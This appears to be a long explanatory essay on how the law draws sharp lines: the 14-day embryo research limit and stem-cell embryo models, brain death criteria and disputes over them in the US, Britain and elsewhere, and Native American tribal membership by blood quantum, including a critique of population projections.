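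Origo's *Brit tudósok lazítani akarnak az embrió kíséltetekre vonatkozó törvényen* (2023) describes a British consultation in which 70 people spent 15 hours discussing the limit with scientists, ethicists and others. Most supported extending or changing the limit if the new rules were strict, though participants worried that a change could lead to genetically altered people. The group was small, and its views may differ from those of people who have not spent hours with experts.

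In 2024 the British regulator recommended a limit of 28 days (PET, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Supporters argue that an embryo cannot feel pain at that age. The neural tube also visibly closes at about that time, which could provide a biological check for day 28, much as the primitive streak does for day 14.

Some supporters also argue from the embryo's potential. The philosopher Elselijn Kingma argues that a research embryo loses its potential to become a person once it is too old to implant in a womb. If so, potential is a reason to protect an embryo on day 2 but not on day 20, and the usual assumption that older embryos deserve more protection is backwards. Opponents can reply that the embryo lost its potential only because people chose to keep it in a dish, and that those people cannot use the loss as an excuse.

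Britain still had the 14-day limit in late 2026. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, was reviewing the science, the ethics and public opinion, and had held a citizens' summit with more than 100 participants. It planned to publish its final report that autumn. In early December, the council's *Public dialogue* still presented the future of the rule as an open question. The stem-cell society had revised its guidelines again in 2025 but did not restore a 14-day limit.

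Dutch legislators kept the 14-day maximum but changed another part of the compromise. In November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). Embryos left over from fertility treatment were already too old for studying the first hours after fertilisation. Warnock's committee had split almost as closely over whether to allow the creation of embryos for research.

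### Embryo models with no first day

Scientists can now grow structures that resemble embryos from stem cells, without using an egg or sperm. Stem cells can develop into many other types of cell, and under certain conditions they organise themselves into these embryo models. Because the models have no date of fertilisation, there is no starting point for counting the 14 days.

Models can develop faster than embryos or begin partway through development, so counting days from the start of the experiment would not solve the problem. In 2023 a team led by Jacob Hanna at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew models that resembled a 14-day embryo after eight days. In 2020 Naomi Moris and colleagues grew simpler models, called gastruloids, that shared some features with an embryo of about 20 days after only three. Gastruloids lack the tissues needed to form a brain or a placenta, so they are more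 advanced than a 14-day embryo in only some respects.

The primitive streak is not a reliable basis for limits on embryo models. In 2017 John Aach, George Church and colleagues pointed out that a model might develop later features without ever forming a streak. They proposed basing limits instead on features that matter morally, such as the structures needed to feel pain. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) presents another ethical framework, by Moris and colleagues.

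A test based on features comes closer to what many people care about, but it is much harder to apply than a count of days. Scientists do not know exactly which structures make pain possible, and someone would have to examine each type of model. Warnock chose a number to avoid such investigations.

Another proposal, made by Nicolas Rivron and colleagues in 2023, is that the law should treat a group of human cells as an embryo if, with the right support, it has the potential to form a fetus. Testing this directly would mean putting a human embryo model into a womb, which would be unethical, so they proposed two indirect tests. The first is whether human models develop reliably and faithfully up to a given stage. The second is whether similar models made from animal cells can grow into living, fertile animals.

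Researchers at the University of Sydney have since built a tool that could help with the first test. They combined data on gene activity in more than 14,000 cells from real embryos and used it to assess four methods of making blastoids, models of the embryo at about the end of its first week. None fully reproduced a natural embryo, according to Cadena 3's *Modelos de embriones humanos cultivados en laboratorio presentan sorpresas en su desarrollo*. Because resemblance is a matter of degree, a legal test would still need a cutoff for how closely a model must resemble an embryo.

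Australian law already uses a test of potential. Its definition of a human embryo includes anything with a human genome that began developing by a process other than fertilisation, if it could reach the stage at which the primitive streak appears. In 2021 the Australian regulator decided that this definition covered iBlastoids, although the scientists who had made them from adult skin cells regarded them as models of embryos.

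The stem-cell society's 2025 guidelines require each project to have a scientific reason and a defined endpoint, rather than setting a single limit. They ban transferring an embryo model into a womb or growing one to the point of possible viability, but leave most other judgments to review committees.

A count of days worked as a proxy for development because every embryo began with fertilisation and grew at roughly the same speed. The proxy fails when either condition doesn't hold. A definition of "human" based on having human parents would fail similarly if someone built a being that was like other people in every respect except its origin.

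### Broken promise or revised bargain

In 1984, the three members of Warnock's committee who opposed all experiments on embryos predicted that researchers would gradually weaken any limit. They noted that some people already wanted to go past day 14. Moving the limit soon after researchers reached it would seem to confirm the three members' prediction. PET's *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* objects to banning research while it is useless and then legalising it once it becomes useful.

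Opponents of embryo research have a legitimate complaint here. When researchers could not keep embryos alive to day 14, the limit did not restrict their work in practice, so a promise to stop there mattered only if it would hold once stopping meant giving up research. Opponents also have reason to doubt that a 28-day limit would be the last extension. The Warnock Report said that the nervous system probably starts working considerably later in pregnancy, so an argument based only on pain could support a limit well beyond day 28.

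On the other side, the committee was balancing respect for embryos against the benefits of research, and it never claimed that an embryo suddenly gains moral status on day 14. It said it could respond only to what it knew and could realistically foresee. A 15-day embryo is biologically the same as it was in 1984, but scientists can now learn much more from one. Under the earlier formula for age limits, that is a reason to reconsider the cutoff, because wrongly forbidding the research used to do almost no harm and now does a good deal.

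This second view fits the history better, because the limit was openly a compromise. But being able to grow older embryos does not by itself justify doing so. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule* quotes a 2021 Hastings report that describes technical ability and the promise of new knowledge as necessary for a change, but apparently not sufficient. Supporters of a 28-day limit also need to explain why the same reasoning would not soon justify 42 days.

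Warnock thought changing the limit would require an inquiry as elaborate as her original one, with many non-scientists among its members. Parliament might still move the limit over opponents' objections after such an inquiry, but they would have had a chance to argue their case, which opponents did not get when the viability line shifted under *Roe*.

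## Brain death: an expert definition and its exceptions

Brain death is the permanent loss of brain function in a patient whose heart still beats because a ventilator supplies the body with oxygen. The patient's skin is warm and the kidneys make urine. In every American state, doctors who confirm brain death can declare the patient dead, just as if the heart had stopped. Brain death is a line near the end of life, whereas the 14-day limit and the viability line concern its start. Doctors proposed brain death as a standard before any legislature voted on it.

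### How ventilators changed dying

Dying is gradual. Brain cells begin to die within minutes of losing oxygen, while skin cells can survive for many hours. This rarely troubled doctors or courts, because the heart, lungs and brain used to fail almost together and it hardly mattered which one a doctor checked.

American judges could therefore treat death as an instant. *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), by the Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School, describes two cases about which of two people had died first. In *Thomas v. Anderson* (1950), a California court held that death "is not a continuous event" and happens at a precise time. In *Smith v. Smith* (1958), a man died at the scene of a car crash, and his wife died in hospital 17 days later without regaining consciousness. Someone argued in court that they had died together because both had lost the power to will at the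 same moment. The Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed this argument and said that a person who is breathing, though unconscious, is not dead.

By then ventilators were spreading through hospitals. A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe, and the heart, which has its own pacemaker, can keep beating as long as it gets oxygen. In 1959 the French neurologists Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described patients in a state "beyond coma", with no reflexes, no breathing of their own and no detectable electrical activity in the brain. Their hearts still beat, but they lacked the other traditional signs of life, so doctors had to decide which signs mattered.

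A doctor filling in a death certificate needs a time of death, but the World Medical Association accepted in 1968 that different cells die at different times. In a passage that Time quoted, it said the exact point of death mattered less than certainty that the process had become irreversible.

### The Harvard committee's reasons

In 1968 a thirteen-member committee at Harvard Medical School, led by the anesthesiologist Henry Beecher, proposed that patients whose brains had permanently stopped functioning be treated as dead. The committee first cited the burden on the patients, their families, hospitals and other patients who needed the beds. It also said that obsolete criteria for death could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplants.

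Surgeons had transplanted a human heart for the first time in December 1967. Under the traditional definition of death, a surgeon who removed a beating heart killed the donor. Two committee members, Joseph Murray and John Merrill, had helped perform the first successful kidney transplant.

Critics have argued ever since that the need for organs tainted the definition. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought nobody knew exactly where life ended, so doctors should err on the side of treating the patient as alive. He objected to declaring the patient dead so that the ventilator could stay on while surgeons took the organs, but not to turning off the ventilator and letting the patient die.

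The committee's report gave its critics some support. A heavy burden may be a good reason to stop treatment, but neither that burden nor a shortage of organs is evidence that the patient has died. The committee wrote that an organ with no chance of working again is "for all practical purposes dead", which shows at most that the brain is dead. It also advised doctors to declare death before turning off the ventilator, for their own legal protection. Otherwise they would be turning it off on someone the law still considered alive.

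Still, people can have a self-interested reason for drawing a line in the right place. Mollaret and Goulon described the condition eight years before the first heart transplant, and hospitals would have had to decide what to do with these patients even without transplants. The committee also wanted the doctors who declared a patient dead to take no part in later transplanting that patient's organs. In *History of brain death as death*, De Georgia suggests that some of the lasting controversies may come from misunderstanding this history.

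The Harvard committee's members knew very well the consequences of the line they were drawing, unlike the jurors Kolber criticized. They acknowledged that the question was moral, religious and legal as well as medical, but thought no new statute should be necessary if doctors agreed on the new criterion.

### Concept, criterion and tests

In 1981 the neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues distinguished the concept of death from the criterion and the tests for it. The concept is what it means to be dead, which they defined as the permanent end of the organism as a whole. Its parts no longer work together, though some may survive separately. The criterion is the bodily change that makes the concept apply, and they chose the loss of function in the entire brain. Doctors use the tests to find out whether that change has happened.

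Neurologists can say whether a test detects the loss of a brain function, but they have no special authority over what it means to be dead, which is a philosophical and often religious question.

American legislators set the criterion for death and left the tests to doctors. By 1980 the states had different statutes, and *Defining Death Anew* describes people's discomfort that identical patients could be dead in one place and alive in another. That August the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, published the *Uniform Determination of Death Act*. Under the Act, a person is dead once they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Doctors must determine this by "accepted medical standards". The law professor Thaddeus Pope notes that 40 of 56 American jurisdictions have adopted the Act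 and that the others have very similar rules.

An official comment on the Act advises states not to combine it with their organ donation laws, because it should apply to everyone. This partly answers the charge that the demand for organs tainted the definition, since the Act also applies to brain-dead patients whose organs nobody wants.

### The bedside tests

Doctors cannot examine every function of the brain. MSD Manuals' *Guidelines for Determining Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria*, based on a 2023 American guideline, describes what they do instead.

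1. They establish the cause of the coma and confirm that the injury is severe enough to explain a permanent loss of all brain function.
2. They rule out conditions that can imitate brain death, such as sedative drugs, low blood pressure, disturbed blood chemistry or a body temperature below 36°C.
3. They check that the patient does not respond to sights, sounds or touch. Movements that come only from the spinal cord do not count as responses.
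4. They test reflexes that depend on the brainstem, the stalk joining the brain to the spinal cord. The pupils must not react to light, and the patient must not blink when something touches the eye, or cough or gag. The eyes must not move when a doctor turns the head or puts ice water in the ear.
5. They take the patient off the ventilator to see whether the patient tries to breathe. This is the apnea test.
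6. If they cannot complete these steps or the results are unclear, they may look for electrical activity in the brain or for blood flowing to it.

The apnea test depends on carbon dioxide, which builds up in the blood when someone stops breathing and normally causes a strong urge to breathe. Doctors first give pure oxygen for at least ten minutes and check that the carbon dioxide pressure in the patient's arteries is between 35 and 45 millimeters of mercury (mm Hg). They then disconnect the ventilator but keep supplying oxygen through a tube, so that carbon dioxide can rise while the body still gets oxygen.

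The result counts toward brain death only if the patient has not breathed by the time the pressure has reached 60 mm Hg and risen by at least 20. The pressure must therefore reach 60 in a patient who starts at 40, and 70 in someone with chronic lung disease who starts at 50.

Other countries have used different cutoffs. The Brazilian document *Guidelines for the assessment and acceptance of potential brain-dead organ donors* (2016) gives 55 mm Hg for Brazil and 50 for Britain, and *Optimal duration of the apnea test for determining brain death* gives 50 for South Korea. Suppose a badly damaged brainstem would trigger a breath only at 55. A doctor who stopped the test at 50 would record no breathing, while one who continued to 60 would see the breath and could not declare the patient dead.

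The Harvard committee's test used a time limit of three minutes with the ventilator off. Carbon dioxide in the blood typically rises by about 3 mm Hg a minute, so a patient who started at 40 mm Hg would have reached only about 49.

The other steps also have cutoffs. The Harvard committee excluded patients colder than 32.2°C, and today's limit is almost four degrees higher. The current guideline gives ranges for blood chemistry, such as 130 to 160 millimoles of sodium per liter. The American Academy of Neurology's *2023 Brain Death Guideline* (2023) describes these limits as "practical thresholds based on consensus only".

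Under Guideline Central's *Pediatric and Adult Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria* (2023), doctors also cannot declare brain death in an infant younger than 37 weeks, counted from the start of the pregnancy, so a baby born at 35 weeks would have to be at least two weeks old. One reason for caution, according to *Quality improvement in the determination of death by neurologic criteria*, is that an infant's brainstem may withstand a lack of oxygen better than an adult's.

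Most of these cutoffs err on the side of calling the patient alive. This fits Berg's advice about unequal mistakes, because declaring a living person dead is much worse than ventilating a dead one for another day.

### Britain's brainstem criterion

British doctors use much the same bedside tests but a different criterion. The medical royal colleges described the tests in 1976 and said in 1979 that patients who met them were dead. They later defined death as the irreversible loss of both the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe. Both capacities depend on the brainstem, which controls breathing and keeps the rest of the brain awake. No British statute defines death, but the courts have accepted the doctors' criterion.

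| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The organism no longer works as a whole | The person can never again be conscious or breathe |
| Criterion | No function anywhere in the brain | No function in the brainstem |
| Main tests | Coma, no brainstem reflexes, no breathing | Coma, no brainstem reflexes, no breathing |

The British and American criteria can conflict when a stroke destroys the brainstem but spares the upper part of the brain, which may still have a blood supply and some electrical activity. The patient is dead in Britain but not under the wording of the American Act. Such cases are rare, but they worry people who think some consciousness might remain. British doctors reply that the upper brain cannot be conscious unless the brainstem keeps it awake. Good evidence supports this, though no one can confirm it by asking such a patient.

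The British criterion has a practical advantage because the bedside tests mainly examine the brainstem. American doctors use nearly the same tests to establish that the entire brain has stopped functioning.

### A working gland in a dead patient

The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, helps control hormones and body temperature. It also produces vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. Without vasopressin, a patient passes large amounts of dilute urine. Some patients meet every test for brain death but never develop this problem, so their hypothalamus is evidently still working. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely.

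These patients have not lost "all functions of the entire brain", the statute's standard for brain death, yet American doctors routinely declare them dead. More careful testing would not fix this, because doctors do not test the hypothalamus. An AI that followed the statute's words exactly would count as alive some patients whom American hospitals have declared dead.

Bernat answers that only the brain's critical functions matter, and that releasing a hormone is not one of them. This is sensible medically, since hardly anyone thinks a person is alive because their salt balance is normal. But it is odd for legislators to have written "all" functions if they meant only the critical ones.

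Others rely on the Act's reference to accepted medical standards. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* (2025) notes that some neurologists want the American Academy of Neurology's guidelines to count as those standards. But the Act requires doctors to use accepted standards to determine whether all functions have stopped, and it does not obviously let them decide that some functions may continue.

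Doctors could instead start testing the hypothalamus. That would bring practice into line with the statute, but hospitals would have to regard some patients as alive even though they will never wake or breathe again. The other way to remove the mismatch is to change the statute.

### Are these patients really dead?

The neurologist Alan Shewmon once defended the view that brain death is death, then changed his mind. In *Apologia* (Shewmon, 1997), he argued that brain-dead patients whose other organs still work are "fatally injured and in a deep coma" but not dead. In his view, death comes when damage to many vital systems passes a point of no return, usually about 20 to 30 minutes after circulation stops at normal body temperature.

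The following year he published a review of about 175 brain-dead patients whose bodies had survived for at least a week, one of them for more than 14 years. With a ventilator and nursing care, such bodies can heal wounds, fight infections and grow, and some have sustained pregnancies for months. This is a serious problem for Bernat's concept, because the parts of these bodies still seem to work together.

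Robert Truog, an intensive care doctor at Harvard, agrees that brain-dead patients are biologically alive. He would still let them donate vital organs if they or their families had consented, because taking the organs does not harm someone who is permanently unconscious and about to die. He has also compared brain death with legal blindness, since a legally blind person may see a little, but the law has good reasons to treat that person as blind.

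The comparison accurately describes what a cutoff does, but a person loses no protection by being classified as legally blind. Truog's proposal would also require giving up the dead donor rule, which forbids surgeons to take vital organs from living people. Many doctors fear that fewer people would agree to donate if the law described donation as a permissible killing.

Bernat replies to Shewmon that a brain-dead body is a collection of living parts that machines and nurses keep going, and that the organism has lost the functions that made it a whole. He admits that the whole-brain criterion is inconsistent in places but thinks it works well enough for public policy. Shewmon's best counterexample is a patient whose spinal cord is cut high in the neck. The brain has also lost control of breathing and most of the body, yet everyone agrees that the patient is alive. The obvious difference is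 that this patient can be conscious, which suggests that integration is not what people really care about.

In a 2008 report, the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the U.S. government, accepted much of Shewmon's evidence, but most members still defended the existing line. They argued that a living organism must have a drive to get what it needs from its surroundings, and that either consciousness or the drive to breathe shows that it does. By this standard, a paralyzed patient who is conscious is alive, as is an unconscious patient who breathes on their own, but a patient with neither consciousness nor the drive to breathe is dead.

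This comes close to the British definition, and it explains the tests better than Bernat's account. But a brain-dead body also takes in food and oxygen with help and fights germs from outside. The Council had to say that these exchanges do not count because nothing in the patient seeks them. This might not convince someone who did not already want to keep the existing line.

### Jahi McMath

In December 2013, 13-year-old Jahi McMath had throat surgery for sleep apnea at a children's hospital in Oakland, California. She bled heavily and her heart stopped. Three days after the operation, doctors declared her brain-dead. Her Christian family believed she was alive as long as her heart was beating, and went to court to keep her on the ventilator. The judge appointed a Stanford neurologist, who examined her and agreed with the hospital. California issued a death certificate dated December 12.

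In January 2014 her family moved her to New Jersey, where state law let them reject brain death on religious grounds. A hospital there treated her as a living patient, and nurses later cared for her in an apartment. She grew and went through puberty.

Shewmon studied videos in which she seemed to move when her mother asked her to, and concluded that she had become minimally conscious at times. LifeSiteNews' *New Kentucky law protects vulnerable people from organ harvesting*, an article on an advocacy site that opposes the brain death standard, also cites changes in her heart rate when she heard her mother's voice. Other neurologists were skeptical. No one repeated the full set of brain death tests, so it is unclear whether she recovered some function, the original diagnosis was wrong, or her family saw meaning in reflexes.

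Her legal status affected the damages available as well as her treatment. California limited damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases to $250,000, but a living patient could also claim the cost of years of care. In 2017 a California judge refused to treat the first death certificate as final and left a jury to decide whether she was alive. She died of bleeding and liver failure in June 2018, before any trial, and New Jersey issued a second death certificate, dated four and a half years after the first.

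### Letting people choose

New Jersey's 1991 law came largely from the concerns of Orthodox Jews, some of whom believe that a person with a heartbeat is alive. *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* describes it as the most notable departure from the uniform Act. If doctors have reason to believe that declaring brain death would violate a patient's religious beliefs, they must wait until circulation and breathing stop before declaring death. Insurers cannot refuse to pay because of those beliefs. New York still treats a brain-dead patient as legally dead, but it requires hospitals to make reasonable accommodation for religious and moral objections, which usually means extra time on the ventilator.

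Japan treats brain death as death only after someone has consented to organ donation, whereas New Jersey applies the standard unless the person objects. Under Japan's 1997 transplant law, the patient had to have agreed in writing to both the diagnosis and organ donation, and the family could not object. Everyone else was legally alive until their heart stopped. Since 2010, families have been able to consent if the patient left no refusal.

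These laws let people live by their own view of what death is. Death is not a purely medical concept, so there is a good case for allowing this, especially when few people use the exemption. But people can choose only among positions that many informed people already accept. Neither law lets a person remain legally alive after the heart has stopped for good, or lets someone who is still breathing choose to count as dead.

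The date of death also matters to other people, because it can decide who inherits, whether a widow may remarry and whether an insurer keeps paying. It can affect a criminal charge too. If an attacker in New Jersey injures two people in the same way and leaves both brain-dead, but one has a religious objection to being declared dead on that basis, only the other is legally dead.

A young child has no settled religious beliefs, so parents effectively choose for the child. The New Jersey exemption also covers only religious objections, although an atheist can accept Shewmon's argument. An exemption for every sincere objection would be fairer, but more people would use it, and intensive care beds are scarce.

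### A revision that stalled

In 2023 American medical societies updated the tests for brain death, replacing separate guidelines for adults and children with a single one (American Academy of Neurology, *New Guidance Issued on the Determination of Brain Death*, 2023). A panel of 20 experts wrote it by consensus because there was little high-quality evidence. The guideline allows doctors to declare death even if the hypothalamus is still releasing hormones.

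MDedge's *New guidelines for determining brain death released* describes the standard as a "permanent" loss of brain function, while the Act requires an "irreversible" one. Doctors usually call a loss permanent if the function will not return by itself and nobody will try to restore it. A loss is irreversible if nobody could restore the function. For example, if a patient has refused resuscitation, a heart that has just stopped may have stopped permanently even though a doctor could restart it.

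The Uniform Law Commission was trying to revise the Act at the same time. Its June 2023 draft, *Determination of Death Act*, offered two versions. One kept the existing wording. The other replaced "irreversible" with "permanent" and "all functions of the entire brain" with permanent coma, loss of spontaneous breathing and loss of brainstem reflexes. The second version would have made the statute match the tests and brought it close to the British criterion.

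Supporters saw this as an honest description of what doctors already did. Opponents thought legislators should not lower the standard to excuse doctors who had failed to meet it, and some wanted a wider right to opt out. The commission paused the work in September 2023 without an agreed text, so the old Act remains in force and its standard still doesn't match medical practice.

A newer transplant technique raises a similar problem for circulatory death. After a donor's heart has stopped and doctors have declared death, surgeons use a pump to restore blood flow to the organs while blocking it from the brain. NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) quotes the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross, who says this means taking organs from "people who are no longer dead". Defenders usually argue that the patient stays dead because the brain gets no blood. This applies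 a brain-based standard to a death that doctors declared because circulation had stopped.

The transplant surgeon Claire Morgan told NPR that she and others had seen signs of life when blood reached the brain during the procedure. In November 2026 the board of the national transplant network approved its first uniform rules for the procedure. The rules require surgeons to clamp the vessels leading to the brain and also open them, so that any blood that gets past the clamps drains away.

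### Recent disputes in Kentucky and Texas

Kentucky's new law came from a plan to take organs from a patient there, TJ Hoover, in 2021. Hoover opened his eyes on the way to the operating room and later thrashed and cried. Doctors refused to continue, and he survived. The plan was to withdraw life support and take his organs after his heart stopped, so his case does not show that the bedside tests failed, although LifeSiteNews calls him "brain dead". Federal investigators then reviewed 351 donations that families had authorized but were never completed. They found 73 in which neurological signs should have stopped the process sooner, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HHS highlights 'major' organ donor safety overhaul following procurement investigation*.

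*What Kentucky's new organ donation law means for patients and families* (Brown, 2026) describes how the case inspired the state's 2026 Act. *HB 510* (Kentucky Legislature, 2026) requires the team to pause any organ removal if a listed person, such as a nurse or the patient's spouse, reports a possible sign of life, a change in neurological condition or doubt about the declaration of death.

Movement can trigger a pause under Kentucky's Act, while the brain death guideline lets doctors attribute some movements to the spinal cord. LifeSiteNews sees a conflict between the two, but it is limited because a pause gives doctors time to check and does not make the patient legally alive. The Kentucky Legislature also specified that the Act does not conflict with the state's definition of death. Some pauses will involve correctly diagnosed patients, but the delay is minor compared with missing a patient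 who is alive.

In Texas, parents went to court to stop doctors from testing whether their daughter was brain-dead. Two-year-old Annelise Camp had nearly drowned in a hotel pool in May 2026. WTOP News' *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* (2026) explains that hospitals normally need no permission for these tests. Her parents objected on religious grounds and wanted more time for her to recover, and a judge granted a temporary injunction. Without the tests, doctors could not declare her brain-dead, so she remained legally alive whatever the condition of her brain.

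Refusing the tests also created difficulties for the family. The hospital asked 36 other hospitals to take her, but 35 declined and the last wanted the tests before deciding. The family eventually moved her to Louisiana and later back to Texas, where she died in August after doctors removed her breathing tubes, according to the Associated Press' *A 2-year-old at the center of a Texas brain-death dispute* (2026).

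State representative Steve Toth wants families to have a right to contest testing and ultimately wants to abolish brain death as a diagnosis. David Magnus, a bioethicist at Stanford, warns that this would fill intensive care beds with patients who cannot recover and reduce the supply of organs. The Harvard committee raised the same two concerns in 1968. They are good reasons to have a legal cutoff, but they will not persuade parents who believe their daughter is still alive.

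## Tribal membership by blood quantum

Native American tribes in the United States are self-governing nations that decide who their citizens are. Most use blood quantum, the fraction of a person's ancestry that counts as belonging to the tribe. An enrolled citizen can vote in tribal elections and may qualify for certain health services and scholarships, according to La Nación's *Crow Legislature rejects bill to expand enrollment*. People a tribe turns away may have no legal tie to the community they grew up in.

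### How the fraction falls

A child's blood quantum is the average of the parents'. If the mother is one half Chippewa and the father one quarter, the child is three eighths. A parent from outside the tribe counts as zero, so the children of a member and an outsider have half the member's fraction.

If a person with full blood quantum and all of their descendants have children only with people who have none, the fraction after *n* generations is 1/2ⁿ, which is one half for the children, one quarter for the grandchildren and one eighth for the great-grandchildren. Many tribes require one quarter, so in those tribes the grandchildren can enroll but the great-grandchildren cannot. MPR News' *Minnesota Chippewa Tribe awaits results of blood quantum referendum vote* (2022) describes a mother who has exactly the required quarter and cannot enroll her children, who have one eighth.

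Under a one-quarter rule, parents with blood quantums *q* and *p* can enroll their child only if (*q* + *p*)/2 ≥ 1/4, or *p* ≥ 1/2 − *q*. A parent with one half or more can have an eligible child with any partner. A parent with three eighths needs a partner with at least one eighth, and a parent with one quarter needs a partner with at least one quarter.

The table shows an invented tribe that starts with 1,000 people of full quantum. Everyone marries an outsider and has two children.

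| Generation | Descendants | Fraction | Eligible at 1/4 | Eligible at 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Children | 2,000 | 1/2 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Grandchildren | 4,000 | 1/4 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Great-grandchildren | 8,000 | 1/8 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Great-great-grandchildren | 16,000 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |

Each generation is twice as large as the one before, until no child qualifies. Lowering the minimum to one eighth delays this by one generation. Real tribes shrink more gradually because their members start with different fractions of tribal ancestry and some marry each other.

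Blood quantum rules also disadvantage people with ancestors in several tribes. A child whose eight great-grandparents came from eight different tribes has only Native ancestors, but she is one eighth of each, so she would not qualify for any tribe that requires a quarter of its own blood.

### Descent from a base roll

Some tribes instead use lineal descent, which admits any descendant of a person on the base roll, regardless of blood quantum. The base roll is a list of members fixed at one date, and it provides the initial members that a descent rule needs.

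Lineal descent has the same structure as the neuron series. If one person in the line belongs, so does the next. A tribe that uses this rule accepts that someone with a single ancestor on the roll ten generations back, and a blood quantum of 1/1,024, would be a citizen. This is not a paradox, because the tribe treats citizenship as something passed from parent to child, like a surname, and does not have to claim that the last person in the line resembles the first.

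Blood quantum rules need a base roll, because each person's fraction is calculated from fractions recorded for their ancestors. (Canada's rule for Indian status counts generations instead of fractions.) The constitution of the Minnesota Chippewa Tribe, a union of six bands, uses a roll dated April 14, 1941. It admits children born between that date and July 3, 1961 if they have any Minnesota Chippewa blood and a parent on the roll, provided that someone applied for them by July 1962. Children born later need at least one quarter Minnesota Chippewa blood. A girl with one eighth who was born in June 1961 could therefore enroll if someone applied in time, but a sister with the same fraction born a year later could not.

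### Where the fractions came from

In 1887 Congress passed the General Allotment Act to break up the land that tribes held in common. Under this policy the government gave plots to individual Native Americans and opened much of the remaining land to settlers, so officials needed lists of who was entitled to a plot. Around 1900 a federal body called the Dawes Commission drew up such lists, known as the Dawes Rolls, for the Cherokee, Choctaw, Chickasaw, Muscogee (Creek) and Seminole nations in what is now eastern Oklahoma.

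The commission's clerks recorded a fraction for each person they listed as Indian "by blood". They put Freedmen (Black people these nations had enslaved, and their descendants) on separate rolls with no fraction. KGOU's *Freedmen descendants file federal lawsuit* (2026) notes that some Muscogee Freedmen had both Muscogee and African ancestors. The clerks often sorted people by how they looked, so a person with a Muscogee father and a Black mother could end up on the Freedmen roll, with no record of the father's ancestry.

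The fractions soon affected who could sell land. In 1908 Congress lifted all restrictions on sales by people whom the rolls listed as less than half Indian, but kept them in full for those listed as three quarters or more. Congress used the fraction as a proxy for the ability to manage property, assuming that white ancestry made people better at it. At White Earth, a Chippewa reservation in Minnesota, a similar law let "mixed-blood" adults sell their land. When people disputed who counted as mixed, the government brought in anthropologists, who compared people's hair and scratched their chests to see how the skin reddened.

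The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 ended allotment and encouraged tribes to write constitutions. For its own purposes, it defined "Indian" to include members of recognized tribes, some of their descendants living on reservations, and anyone else with at least one-half Indian blood. The Act did not require tribes to set a minimum blood fraction for membership, but many of the constitutions they wrote with federal officials included one. The Minnesota Chippewa Tribe adopted its one-quarter rule in the early 1960s under pressure from the Bureau of Indian Affairs, according to MPR News' *Chippewa Tribe members vote to eliminate blood quantum* (2022).

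Mistakes in the old rolls still affect membership because every later fraction is calculated from those rolls. Majel Russell, an attorney for the Crow Tribe in Montana, told its legislators that federal agents had sometimes given children of the same parents different fractions. Suppose a clerk wrote down one half for a woman who had full quantum, and her descendants married outsiders. Her children would have one quarter on record instead of one half, and her grandchildren one eighth instead of one quarter. Her descendants would fall below the tribe's minimum one generation sooner than they should.

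Blood quantum fractions look more exact over time. A Minnesota Chippewa survey gave 23/64 and 53/128 as examples of how members should report their quantum.

### A projection to the end of the century

That survey was part of a study of how different membership rules would affect the tribe's size. In *Minnesota Chippewa Tribe Population Projections Methodology Report*, MartinRogers and Gillaspy (2014) started from 41,110 enrolled members in 2013 and projected births and deaths. They assumed that women would initially have an average of 2.54 children, falling to about 2.3 by 2063, and that people would live longer. From the survey, they estimated that 48.6 percent of the children born to enrolled women had the required one-quarter blood quantum. At the initial birth rate, that gives about 1.23 enrollable children per woman, below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable.

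The table shows projected membership in 2098, or in 2100 for lineal descent. The second column assumes that nobody now alive joins because of the new rule, and the third adds a generous estimate of the living people who could join under it.

| Rule | Starting from current members | Including newly eligible people |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, from the Minnesota Chippewa Tribe only | 8,993 | |
| 1/4, from any Chippewa tribe | 10,625 | 19,934 |
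| 1/4, from any recognized tribe | 12,141 | 20,063 |
| 1/8, from the Minnesota Chippewa Tribe only | 42,663 | 53,781 |
| Lineal descent from the 1941 roll | | 122,449 to 205,356 |

Under the existing rule, membership would fall by 78 percent. Nearly half the members would be over 65 by late in the century, up from just over a tenth in 2013.

The direction of this result is more reliable than the numbers. The survey reached only 726 of the 3,206 members in its random sample. The quarter-blood projections seem to count only births to enrolled women, which would leave out children who qualify through their fathers and make the decline look too steep. But they also hold the share of eligible children constant throughout the century, although it would probably fall as blood fractions got smaller.

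The projection of 42,663 members in 2098 under a one-eighth minimum is probably too high. Only 65.9 percent of the children in the survey met that minimum, which gives fewer than 1.7 enrollable children per woman, too few to keep membership steady. Counting ancestry from any Chippewa tribe raised the eligible share by 4.8 percentage points and added 140 members by 2018. Lowering the minimum to one eighth raised the share by 17.3 points, so it should have added about 500 members by then, but the study's table has 1,510 more. This suggests that the model counted every child as eligible, which would produce roughly that increase. Extending the pattern of the quarter-blood results gives about 16,000 members in 2098.

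Membership grows under lineal descent because every child of a member qualifies, whoever the other parent is. But the model's estimates for individual bands are poor. Its 2015 estimate for descendants of Mille Lacs members on the 1941 roll was 2,028, less than half the band's 2013 enrollment of 4,406.

The same research organization gave a similar warning to the neighboring Red Lake Nation, which is not part of the Minnesota Chippewa Tribe. Red Lake Nation News (2022) reported that membership could fall below 1,500 by 2122 under the quarter-blood rule. With a minimum of one eighth, it might grow a little and then start to decline within about 50 years. This later decline fits the arithmetic better than the Minnesota study's steady line.

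### The vote and what followed

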